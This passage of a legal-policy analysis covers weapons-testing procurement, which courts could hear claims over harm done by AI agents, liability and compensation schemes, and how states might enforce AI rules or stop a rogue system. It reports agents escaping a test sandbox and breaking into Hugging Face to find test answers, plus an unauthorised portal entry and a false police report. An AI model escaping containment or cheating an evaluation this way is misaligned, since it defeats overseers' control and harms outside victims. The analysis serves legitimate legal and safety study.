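Weapons testing fits existing law more closely than compute accounting does. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons, whether they develop or buy them, and a buyer can hardly meet this duty by relying only on the supplier's claims.

Buyers of weapons with autonomous features often have no independent way to check how the weapons identify targets, when they hold fire or whether their safeguards are still switched on. George Gor and Kofi Yeboah address this problem in a 2026 policy brief for CIGI, a Canadian think tank. *Buyer Beware* (2026), a summary from Gor's institute, The Future Society, cites a study that counted 167 drone systems with autonomous features, some of which may not use AI, acquired by the African Union and 19 African countries between 2000 and 2024.

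Gor and Yeboah want African states to agree on common conditions for buying weapons with autonomous functions. A supplier would have to declare those functions, provide test evidence, and report incidents and significant changes. Assessors would check the weapon on delivery and again after software updates, and the buyer could suspend or end the contract if the supplier's claims proved false. Countries would share a regional team of assessors, who would examine sensitive systems under controlled access. People who saw a weapon fail could report it through a protected channel.

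It makes sense to negotiate the right to test during procurement. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that this is when states carry out legal reviews and set requirements for human control (SIPRI, 2026). A buyer also has more influence before it has paid. Because the right to test would come from a contract, African states would not have to wait for a global treaty.

Sharing assessors would matter because good testing is expensive. To be 95 per cent sure that a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank less than 2 per cent of the time, assessors would need about 150 realistic trials in a row without a mistake. If a software update changed how the drone recognises vehicles, they would have to repeat the trials. Few defence ministries could afford to do this alone for every weapon they buy.

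The African Commission on Nuclear Energy offers a precedent for sharing verification work, but technical staff may be hard to find. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, says that most regional centres in the African Union's early-warning system lack the technical capacity to use AI tools. Those centres would not necessarily test the weapons, but other institutions probably have the same shortage. Suppliers may also refuse the conditions, especially if the buyer is at war and has few other suppliers.

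Gor and Yeboah accept that testing cannot prevent every misuse. A drone that reliably recognises tanks on a test range can still kill civilians if a commander sends it to a crowded market. To find out why the drone was there, investigators would need its mission records and the commander's orders, and the army that launched it would have both.

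## Which courts could hear a case, and who would pay?

Even if investigators have the logs and know who ran an AI agent that did serious damage abroad, the victims need a court with jurisdiction over whoever is responsible and a defendant with money the court can reach. Their options depend heavily on whether they are states, individuals or companies.

### An injured state

The International Court of Justice is the obvious court for a state to use, but it can only hear cases against states that have consented. Just over 70 states, including Australia, have made standing declarations accepting its jurisdiction. The United States announced in 1985 that it was withdrawing its declaration, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it, and China and Russia have no declaration. A treaty clause can also give the Court jurisdiction, but only over disputes about that treaty, and no treaty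 between Australia and the United States obviously covers an AI agent's intrusion. Australia could still file a claim and invite the United States to accept the Court's jurisdiction, as France did after Djibouti filed a claim in 2006, but the United States would have little reason to agree.

The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a standing declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. If an AI agent run by the UK's AI Security Institute entered Dutch government systems without permission, the Netherlands could probably sue. Australia could not, because the British declaration excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth.

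Suing a different state would not remove the need for consent. In 1995 the International Court of Justice refused to decide Portugal's claim against Australia over East Timor, because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction. A victim state therefore probably couldn't get a ruling on how the United States supervises OpenAI by suing a country whose servers an AI agent had passed through.

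An advisory opinion does not require any state's consent. The General Assembly can ask the Court any legal question, including what due diligence requires of states that host AI developers. The climate opinion came a little over two years after the request. Advisory opinions are not binding and award no money, but they can add to political pressure. In 2019 the Court advised the United Kingdom to end its administration of the Chagos Archipelago, and in 2025 the British government signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius. An opinion on AI could at least settle much of the argument over whether due diligence applies in cyberspace.

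If the Court had jurisdiction and found a breach, the responsible state would owe full reparation. This can take three forms:

- Restitution restores the situation that existed before the breach, for example by repairing altered records. It is no longer possible once copies of a stolen model have spread.
- Compensation covers losses that a court can express in money.
- Satisfaction addresses other injury, such as an affront to sovereignty, usually through an apology or a formal declaration that the state broke the law.

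A victim can receive much less compensation than it claims. In 2018 the Court awarded Costa Rica about $379,000 of the $6.7 million it had claimed from Nicaragua for damage to a wetland. The Court refused to cover salaries that Costa Rica would have paid its officials anyway. Under that approach, Australia would recover little in the Medicare case if its main cost was the time of permanent staff.

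States can also settle without a court. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for damage to the building. Australia could also negotiate, but it would have no judge to turn to if the talks failed.

### An injured individual

Individuals cannot bring cases to the International Court of Justice. Human-rights bodies hear complaints from individuals, but only against states. A woman whose photograph Grok altered would have to complain that her government had failed to protect her, and she would normally have to try the national courts first.

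| Body | Who can complain | Effect of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | People within the jurisdiction of any of the Council of Europe's 46 members | Binding on the state, which must pay any award and correct the cause |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Individuals, through a separate commission, against the roughly 20 states that accept the court | Binding, often with detailed orders to investigate or change the law |
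| African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights | Individuals directly, against the few states that allow it | Binding on the state |
| UN Human Rights Committee | Individuals, against the more than 110 states that accept its complaints procedure | Not binding, though states should consider it in good faith |

The European Court usually awards modest sums. It awarded Nikolay Glukhin, the protester on the Moscow metro, €9,800 plus costs. In *K.U. v. Finland*, Finland had to pay the boy €3,000, and the person who had posted the advertisement did not have to pay any of it. The reforms that follow a judgment can matter more than the money, and a committee of the member governments checks whether states carry them out. But the court cannot order a company to change its model.

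Even a non-binding finding can lead a country to change its law. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy, and Australia passed a federal law overriding the ban that year. Many governments do much less in response to such findings. The United States, the United Kingdom and China have not accepted the committee's complaints procedure, though people in Britain can use the European Court of Human Rights. A woman in Jakarta has neither option, because Indonesia has not accepted the procedure and Asia has no regional human-rights court.

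National courts may be more useful to her because they can hear a claim against the company itself. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves, but the court treated the summaries as the company's own statements.

Suing a foreign company is harder. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not proceed. Even if he had won in Australia, the judgment would have been hard to enforce in the United States. A 2010 American statute bars courts there from enforcing foreign defamation judgments unless the foreign law protected speech as strongly as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American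 law too.

### An injured company

Hugging Face is the clearest example of an injured company. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safety filters for its test and left the test environment one narrow connection for installing software. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that software, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

The law firm HSF Kramer thinks a civil claim over such an intrusion raises fewer conceptual problems than a prosecution. The agent is not a legal person, so the claim must be against the people or organisations around it. To prove negligence, the victim must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the loss. The outcome would probably depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, even wrongs they knew nothing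 about, but no court has yet decided whether the same applies to AI agents.

The American hacking statute lets victims sue, but it requires intentional access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) says the statute would probably apply if a person carried out an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but that it is uncertain whether it applies to an agent that nobody directed. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

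A California statute described by the law firm Jones Walker bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still deny that they were careless, or argue that the victim's only loss was financial, which American courts often refuse to compensate in negligence cases between strangers. Hugging Face might answer that the agents had damaged its systems, but whether data counts as property for this purpose is disputed.

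Finding a court would be easy because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. If the agents had instead broken into a web host in Munich, the host could sue in Germany, where the damage occurred, and under EU rules the court would normally apply German law. The host could also sue in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, but the judge would have to decide whether German or Californian law applied.

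Suing in San Francisco has practical advantages. An American court can make the defendant hand over relevant documents before trial, including the agent's logs, which the victim might never otherwise see. The host could also collect any damages there without asking a second country's courts to enforce the judgment.

### When a foreign government is behind the attack

The host would have a much weaker case if a foreign ministry had run the agent. State immunity generally bars national courts from judging another state's governmental acts, although most countries allow claims over that state's commercial dealings and over some injuries on their own territory.

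Ethiopia allegedly infected a Maryland man's computer with spyware, but in 2017 a US federal appeals court threw out his lawsuit. It held that the exception to state immunity for injuries applies only when the whole wrong takes place in the United States, and much of this one had happened abroad. In 2022 a High Court judge in London reached the opposite result under British law, allowing a Saudi dissident to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. The same question would arise if a foreign state operated an AI agent from abroad.

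Winning a case against a government would still not guarantee payment, because a separate immunity protects most government property. A court normally cannot seize an embassy or a central bank's reserves to pay a judgment.

### Collecting a judgment abroad

A private defendant has no such immunity, but its assets may be in another country. If the Munich host won in Germany and OpenAI refused to pay, the host could try to collect from any assets OpenAI had there. If those didn't cover the judgment, the host would have to ask an American court to enforce it. California courts generally enforce foreign judgments for a fixed sum if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction, but the state's statute on foreign judgments does not cover fines or orders to change a model.

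The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes court judgments easier to enforce among its members, which include the EU and the United Kingdom. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Joining might not help the host much, because the Convention's specific rule on injuries covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property. That rule also applies only if the harmful act took place in the country that gave the judgment, and OpenAI ran the test in the United States.

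Compensation can also be hard to obtain when companies in different countries contribute to one product. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and gives patients wrong information. The local company is probably liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. If the local company has little money, an injured patient could win the case and receive almost nothing.

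### Proposals to make developers liable

Rossini identifies a similar gap for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil had earlier argued for strict liability, compulsory insurance and larger punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends a similar combination.

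Strict liability means that a company pays for the harm it causes even if the victim cannot prove carelessness. Suppose a laboratory's tests of AI agents have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of damage to outsiders, an expected cost of $5 million a year. A better test environment that cut the chance to 0.2 per cent would reduce the expected cost to $1 million, so it would clearly be worth buying at $2 million a year.

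Suppose victims can prove carelessness only a quarter of the time under negligence law. Without the better environment, the laboratory expects to pay $1.25 million a year, so it saves money by not spending on the improvement. Under strict liability it expects to pay the full $5 million, and spending $2 million on the better environment would reduce that by $4 million.

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that this doctrine is ready to use for advanced AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that federal AI legislation is moving slowly, which makes lawsuits one of the main ways to seek redress in the near term. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has drafted a model statute that would impose strict liability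 on developers of frontier AI. Its *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove fault when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

American politicians are also debating whether to enforce existing law or pass new law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, while experts warn that existing law may not cover rogue agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents. If the experts are right, the lawsuits the White House prefers may not succeed unless Congress acts first.

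Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, discusses how to develop negligence law for companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products. The outcome of a negligence case can depend on what the company knew, so a developer may prefer not to investigate a risk. Strict liability reduces this problem because a company must pay even if it didn't know about the risk, but punitive damages could bring the problem back. Ramakrishnan also identifies limits in product-liability law, including its poor fit when a developer uses a model internally. The Hugging Face intrusion came from such internal use.

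### When the damage exceeds what one company can pay

Strict liability has less effect on risks that could bankrupt the developer. If a company worth $20 billion causes $60 billion of damage, its victims receive at most a third of their losses. The company also has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $20 billion or $60 billion.

Courts could award punitive damages after smaller accidents to account for the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose one in every thousand accidents of a certain kind would cause $500 billion of damage that nobody could pay. Adding $500 million to the damages for each of the other accidents would make developers bear roughly that cost in advance. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, says state courts could adopt this approach without legislation, but acknowledges that estimating a catastrophe that did not happen is a formidable challenge. A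 judge might find it very hard to defend an estimate of one in a thousand over one in a million, and the lower estimate would reduce the charge to $500,000.

Pooled funds would cover the shortfall. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company can pay. In the example, four other companies would contribute $10 billion each, and the victims would receive the full $60 billion. Companies would have good reason to demand better safety from rivals whose accidents they might have to pay for, but they might also use the scheme to keep small competitors out of the market.

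Tran compares compensation arrangements for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental harm, looking for principles that could carry over to AI. The main candidates are strict liability, concentrating liability on one party, and sharing losses across an industry or among states. Existing schemes combine these in different ways:

- **Nuclear power.** International nuclear treaties make the plant's operator strictly liable, usually up to a limit, and require it to carry insurance. In the United States, all reactor owners must contribute after a major accident, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion.
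- **Vaccines.** An American tax of 75 cents per disease prevented by each dose funds payments to injured people, who do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.
- **Financial crises.** Governments and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund provide emergency money, mainly to stabilise the system and not to compensate each victim.
- **Oil spills.** Shipowners are strictly liable up to a limit, and an international fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea covers some of the rest.

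The oil fund is probably the closest model for compensating people in several countries who are harmed by an AI agent, because it pays victims across borders and the industry finances it. But an oil spill has a visible source and a fairly clear cost, while a corrupted database may cause losses for years. Vaccine compensation is a weaker model. Tran asks why the public should insure a private technology that does not clearly provide a comparable public benefit.

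Tran does not propose a specific institution, because competition between states makes a binding agreement unlikely. A national fund would be easier to create, and the United States could require its own developers to pay for damage abroad. This would cost American taxpayers nothing, but American companies would almost certainly object that their Chinese competitors paid nothing.

### The California suit

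In November 2026, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and three other American non-profits tried to use existing law to stop frontier AI development altogether. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face intrusion, then lists other incidents, including the entry into the Australian portal and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

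The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the groups call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves recursively. The groups want a judge to freeze the most advanced AI development. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

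The law is attractive because a practice can be unfair even if no other statute forbids it. A Californian judge could in principle restrict the building of a dangerous system, which no general rule of international law does. But the plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. It may help them that California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to respond to the practice. Judges may also decline to rule if a case would require them to set complex economic policy, and ordering a freeze on frontier AI would come very close to that.

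A narrower order, such as one requiring better isolation of agent tests, seems more realistic than a freeze. Even if the case succeeded completely, Hugging Face and Australia would receive no money, because the statute lets private plaintiffs obtain injunctions and the return of money but not damages. The order also would not bind developers in China.

### Who has a usable route today?

The injured company has the best chance if it can identify a private defendant with money and sue where that defendant is based. Its claim might still fail because it can't prove carelessness or because the law doesn't cover that type of loss, but a court would hear it and could order the developer to produce its records. An individual can use the same courts, though suing may cost far more than the loss. People in Europe can also complain about their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, but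 this takes several years and the award is usually small.

A state harmed by an American or Chinese company's agent cannot count on any international court to hear its case, but it can sue the company like any other victim. The American hacking statute expressly allows government bodies to sue, so Australia could sue OpenAI in San Francisco. Australia would face the same difficulty over intent as Hugging Face, and winning would not establish whether the United States had met its own duty.

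## What could make a powerful state or company comply?

Most of the companies that build the most advanced AI are in the United States and China, and each country can veto any UN Security Council attempt to punish it. No other body can order sanctions that bind every state. To make either country obey a rule on AI, other governments must apply pressure that it cannot veto or persuade it to accept a constraint in advance. Companies are easier to compel, because they need customers, chips and a government's permission to operate. But a government that backs its companies can protect them from much of this pressure.

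### The Security Council

The Security Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as trade bans and asset freezes, which every UN member must carry out. If those are inadequate, it can authorise force. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and in 2014 the Council applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. An AI system that escaped human control could therefore qualify even if nobody intended harm.

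A Security Council decision under Chapter VII needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, so the United States could veto sanctions against itself. A veto can also end the monitoring of existing sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions stayed in force, but the Council lost its main source of reports on who was breaking them.

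The Security Council could still be powerful against a danger that all five permanent members feared. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups, and no parliament had to ratify the order first. It could require states to license AI laboratories in the same way, but its fifteen members would then be making new law for every other state.

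Diplomats have also designed a procedure in which a veto helps restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" in 2025. Russia and China called it invalid and refused to recognise the restored sanctions, which shows that such a procedure still depends on governments to carry out the result.

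An AI agreement could include a snapback, but the permanent members would have to accept it first, and a similar proposal has failed before. In 1946 the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy, with no veto over the punishment of violators, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, a campaigner's blog post calling for a "Baruch Plan for AI", notes that neither the American plan nor a later Russian one won over all five veto holders. The post suggests trying again with a different treaty-making process, but a new process would not give the strongest states a reason to surrender their veto.

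When the Council does act, it can lose control of how its decision is carried out. In 2011 it authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown the government. Russia and China, which had abstained, accused NATO of exceeding the mandate. They would probably judge a resolution on "containing" a foreign AI system with that experience in mind.

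### Countermeasures

An injured state does not need the Council's permission to take countermeasures. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set the conditions:

- The target must be a state that has actually broken international law. A government that blames the wrong country commits a breach itself.
- The injured state must first demand that the other state comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to protect its rights.
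- The response must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights involved.
- It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- As far as possible it should be reversible, and it must end when the other state complies.

Two cases show how courts judge proportionality. In 1978 France stopped the airline Pan Am from switching to smaller planes in London on its way to Paris, and the United States moved to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal found that the American measure was not clearly disproportionate, although it would probably have cost more than the French one. In the second case, Hungary broke a treaty by abandoning a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the Danube. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary's breach did not justify depriving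 it of its share of the river.

Suppose one state's AI agent corrupts its neighbour's tax records. If that state does not answer a demand for repair, the neighbour could suspend a tax or data-sharing treaty with it. The neighbour could probably also disable the server that runs the agent. If the server also kept a hospital's equipment working, disabling it might endanger patients and would be much harder to defend. The United Kingdom does not accept that a state must always give notice before a covert cyber countermeasure, because a warning would let the target move its systems. This argument has some merit, but a secret countermeasure is hard for anyone else to assess.

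A private company's conduct does not by itself justify countermeasures. Australia could have taken them over the Medicare intrusion only if the United States had breached its own duty of due diligence, which is uncertain. Even then, suspending an agreement with its closest ally might have harmed Australia more than it harmed the United States. Countermeasures work best for states that can withstand the harm to themselves, so they favour powerful states even though every state has the same legal right to use them.

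Allowing other states to help would reduce this imbalance. The Commission could not agree in 2001 on whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures, and left the question open. Estonia said in 2019 that states may take them to support the victim of a cyber operation. France rejected the idea the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that it saw too little state practice to support it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, although few of them had been directly injured. Supporters can cite the freeze as state practice, but most of those governments did not formally call it a countermeasure.

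Collective countermeasures would help a small country that has neither cyber forces nor economic power. They would also let a powerful state present itself as the defender of any victim it chose. Requiring the victim to ask for help, and limiting outsiders to what the victim could lawfully do itself, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

### Sanctions and the supply of chips

Refusing to trade is usually lawful, so a state often need not justify economic pressure as a countermeasure. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule of non-intervention, though it did violate a friendship treaty between the two countries. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit export bans but contain an exception for essential security interests. China challenged the American controls on advanced chips at the WTO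 in December 2022, but the WTO is unlikely to settle the dispute soon because it has no working appeal court.

Chips give some states unusual leverage because few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has persuaded or pressed other governments to restrict exports of chipmaking machines too. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle put pressure on the United States as well, but neither is likely to try, because Taiwan depends on American weapons and ASML relies on American parts and technology.

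The controls were designed to slow China down, and this kind of leverage is poorly suited to enforcing law. A penalty should end when the wrongdoer complies, but there was no rule China could have obeyed to get these restrictions lifted. The American position has also changed for commercial reasons. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Selling exemptions makes it hard for the US to persuade others that it is enforcing a common standard.

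The target can retaliate, too. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Later that month it agreed to suspend them for a year as part of a trade truce. Each round of restrictions on chip exports to China also gives it more reason to develop its own chips, which would gradually weaken the threat of withholding foreign ones.

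Engineers could make the leverage last beyond the sale by designing chips that stop or slow down when a cryptographically signed licence expires. A treaty body could then withhold new licences from a data centre that refused an inspection. This would act faster than a trade ban, and a new licence would restore service, which suits the requirement that countermeasures be reversible.

The legal position depends on consent. If buyers and their governments agreed to the licence in advance, withholding it would probably be lawful. If the United States secretly disabled chips that a foreign government already owned, it would probably violate that state's sovereignty, unless it could justify the act as a countermeasure.

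Mistrust may prevent chips with a built-in off switch from being sold. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, since hackers could exploit them. A switch that can stop a forbidden training run could also stop a hospital's diagnostic system during a trade dispute, so governments would have good reason to reject it unless they shared control over it.

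### Access to the European market

The EU has less control over chips, but it has more than 400 million fairly wealthy consumers. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

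The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $40 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.2 billion. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

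Four months is too short to show how the Commission will use these powers. Its record under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, suggests it may be slow. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. Later that month, the United States announced visa bans on a former European commissioner and four campaigners, accusing them of censorship. People who enforce AI rules against American companies are likely to face similar treatment.

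Market pressure can work faster when a regulator is willing to block a service. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about a month later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. OpenAI wanted access to the Italian market, and the changes were easy to make. If the regulator had demanded that it retrain the model, OpenAI might have stayed away.

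A rule on safety testing may also have wider effects than a rule on what a chatbot displays. X could restrict Grok's images country by country, but when a company tests a model for dangerous hacking abilities, the results apply wherever it sells that model. However, a company can keep its strongest model for internal use, and the AI Act would give the Commission little power over a model that never reached the European market.

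Smaller markets have less influence on their own. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, mentions that middle powers could make access to their markets depend on AI agents meeting certain standards. Brazil, India, Indonesia and the EU together would be hard for a company to abandon. They would need to require the same standards, though, and each would be tempted to accept weaker terms in exchange for investment.

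### Using force to stop an AI system abroad

Force differs from the other measures because the UN Charter prohibits it unless an exception applies. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) lists three exceptions: the territorial state consents, the Security Council authorises force under Chapter VII, or a state acts in self-defence against an armed attack. Some AI researchers and campaigners fear that an AI system could escape human control and resist shutdown. In October 2026, Future of Citizenship asked in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI.

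Consent is the best answer when a government will give it. A government that finds a dangerous AI agent running in one of its data centres can switch off the power or invite foreign experts to help. Enforcement is difficult when the government refuses or cannot act in time.

The argument for self-defence is strongest when an AI system is already killing people. Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack without saying who must carry it out, so a victim state could argue that the attacker's identity does not matter. If an agent on foreign servers were crashing aircraft, it would be hard to tell that state to wait for a diplomatic reply. But if no state or organised group directed the agent, calling its actions an "attack" would go beyond the word's usual meaning. International judges have been reluctant to extend self-defence even to attacks by armed groups that no state controls.

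Self-defence does not justify destroying an AI system merely because it may become dangerous. Most lawyers who accept defence against a future attack require the attack to be imminent. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, saying it would have produced weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, with the United States voting in favour. A data centre where a company is training a powerful model is at least as far from an armed attack as that reactor was. When the United States joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Council did not condemn the strikes, but the United States could have vetoed any resolution that did.

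A defending state's use of AI could also weaken the limit. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* summarises an argument that such AI would justify some earlier strikes, partly because it could calculate the consequences for civilians. This would let a government rely on a forecast that nobody outside it could check, and a government that wanted a war could easily find a model that predicted one.

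#### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Some states claim a right to use force against an armed group on another state's territory, without that state's consent, if that state is unwilling or unable to stop the group's attacks. Turkey used such reasoning to justify operations in northern Iraq in 1996, and the United States used it to justify killing Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. The doctrine remains controversial, but its appeal is that a country should not have to suffer attacks because the attackers chose to operate from a weak state.

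Terranova expects armed groups to acquire weaponised AI and defenders to struggle against it. Almost any host state might then count as "unable", and the least-developed countries would be the most exposed to foreign strikes. Some tests of ability consider whether the host has enough resources, so a host's poverty can in effect help justify attacking it. She would remove "unable" from the doctrine, so that only an unwilling host would lose its protection. She also recommends more regulation and investment in defences against AI.

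Her proposal works well for a government that wants help, because it can consent to foreign assistance. A host that refuses all help while attacks continue begins to look unwilling. But if the government has collapsed or cannot reply quickly enough, removing "unable" would leave the victim waiting while people died. A narrower change would require an offer of help first, except when there is no time for one, but the powerful state would still decide how much time there was.

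Neither version fits a private laboratory that is merely careless. The United States would not accept that a foreign army could bomb a data centre in Texas if Washington were unable to control OpenAI's agents. Powerful states that would reject the doctrine when it applied to them have a weak claim to enforce it against others.

#### Necessity and a shared plan

A state could also plead necessity, which sometimes excuses an unlawful act in the face of grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon outside its territorial waters to burn the leaking oil, and no state protested. The International Law Commission treated this as an example of necessity. However, the owner had abandoned the wreck, and the bombing did not take place in another state's territory.

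Necessity might excuse remotely shutting down foreign servers if an agent was about to cause a disaster and the shutdown did not seriously harm the host country. It almost certainly would not excuse bombing them, because most lawyers think necessity cannot justify an armed attack on another state. A state also cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the danger. If the escaped model came from an American laboratory that the US government had failed to supervise, the United States might lose this excuse.

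A strike could also be useless, because a model that has copied itself to servers in twelve countries will survive the destruction of the servers in one. The building that is hit may also hold the records of banks and hospitals. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) observes that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in a war. The host government might never learn that the target was an AI system, and could reasonably respond as if a foreign state had attacked the country.

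Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, wants governments to have a plan before a superintelligent AI escapes human control. According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he proposes a UN-backed framework with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures, and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. He warns that it would be dangerous for states and companies to react separately. He also asks who could legitimately speak for humanity if people had to negotiate with such a system.

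Truby's plan is less likely than most proposals to be vetoed, since an AI system that nobody controls would threaten both the United States and China. If states agreed to the plan in advance, they would also expect actions that might otherwise be treated as acts of war. But governments may disagree about whether a system has escaped human control. China would be unlikely to shut down a major data centre on American evidence alone, particularly if the shutdown left an American competitor running.

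### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

All these measures respond to breaches, but *Treaty-Following AI* proposes to prevent some of them by changing the AI agents that states use. A treaty-following agent would normally obey its government but refuse any instruction or action that would breach a designated treaty. The proposal adapts an earlier idea, "law-following AI", in which agents would obey domestic law. It also builds on AI companies' existing practice of training models to follow a written document.

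In one possible version, an AI agent would reason through each doubtful action before taking it. Suppose two states agree that their agents will not disrupt each other's power grids. An official then tells an agent to test whether a stolen password opens the control system of a foreign power station.

1. The agent notices that the task may conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers what "disrupt" could mean. Logging in might be harmless, or it might count as the first step of an attack.
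3. If the text is unclear, it looks at other rules of international law or past decisions of a tribunal that the treaty has designated, and ranks the possible readings.
4. It estimates the chance that logging in would breach the treaty, and compares this with the level of legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest something else, such as testing the official's own country's grid.

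A full legal analysis of every action would be slow and expensive. Agents could save it for doubtful cases, reuse the reasoning of other agents or consult a specialised legal agent. The accepted risk of a breach would also have to be set carefully. Even with a limit of 1 per cent per action, an agent that took 1,000 actions at that limit would breach the treaty about ten times on average.

#### Who would interpret the treaty?

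The agent would interpret the treaty for its own use, without binding anyone else. It could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreting a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. The United States has not ratified that convention but accepts that much of it reflects customary law. Alternatively, the parties could write their own rules of interpretation and create a tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow.

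Because agents can read very long texts, negotiators could draft in much more detail than usual, even setting separate rules for named military bases or undersea cables. A clear statement of the treaty's aims would help stop agents from exploiting gaps in the wording. For example, an agent might conclude that the treaty binds states and therefore does not apply to it. The parties could close this gap by naming the agents the treaty covers and accepting responsibility for what they do.

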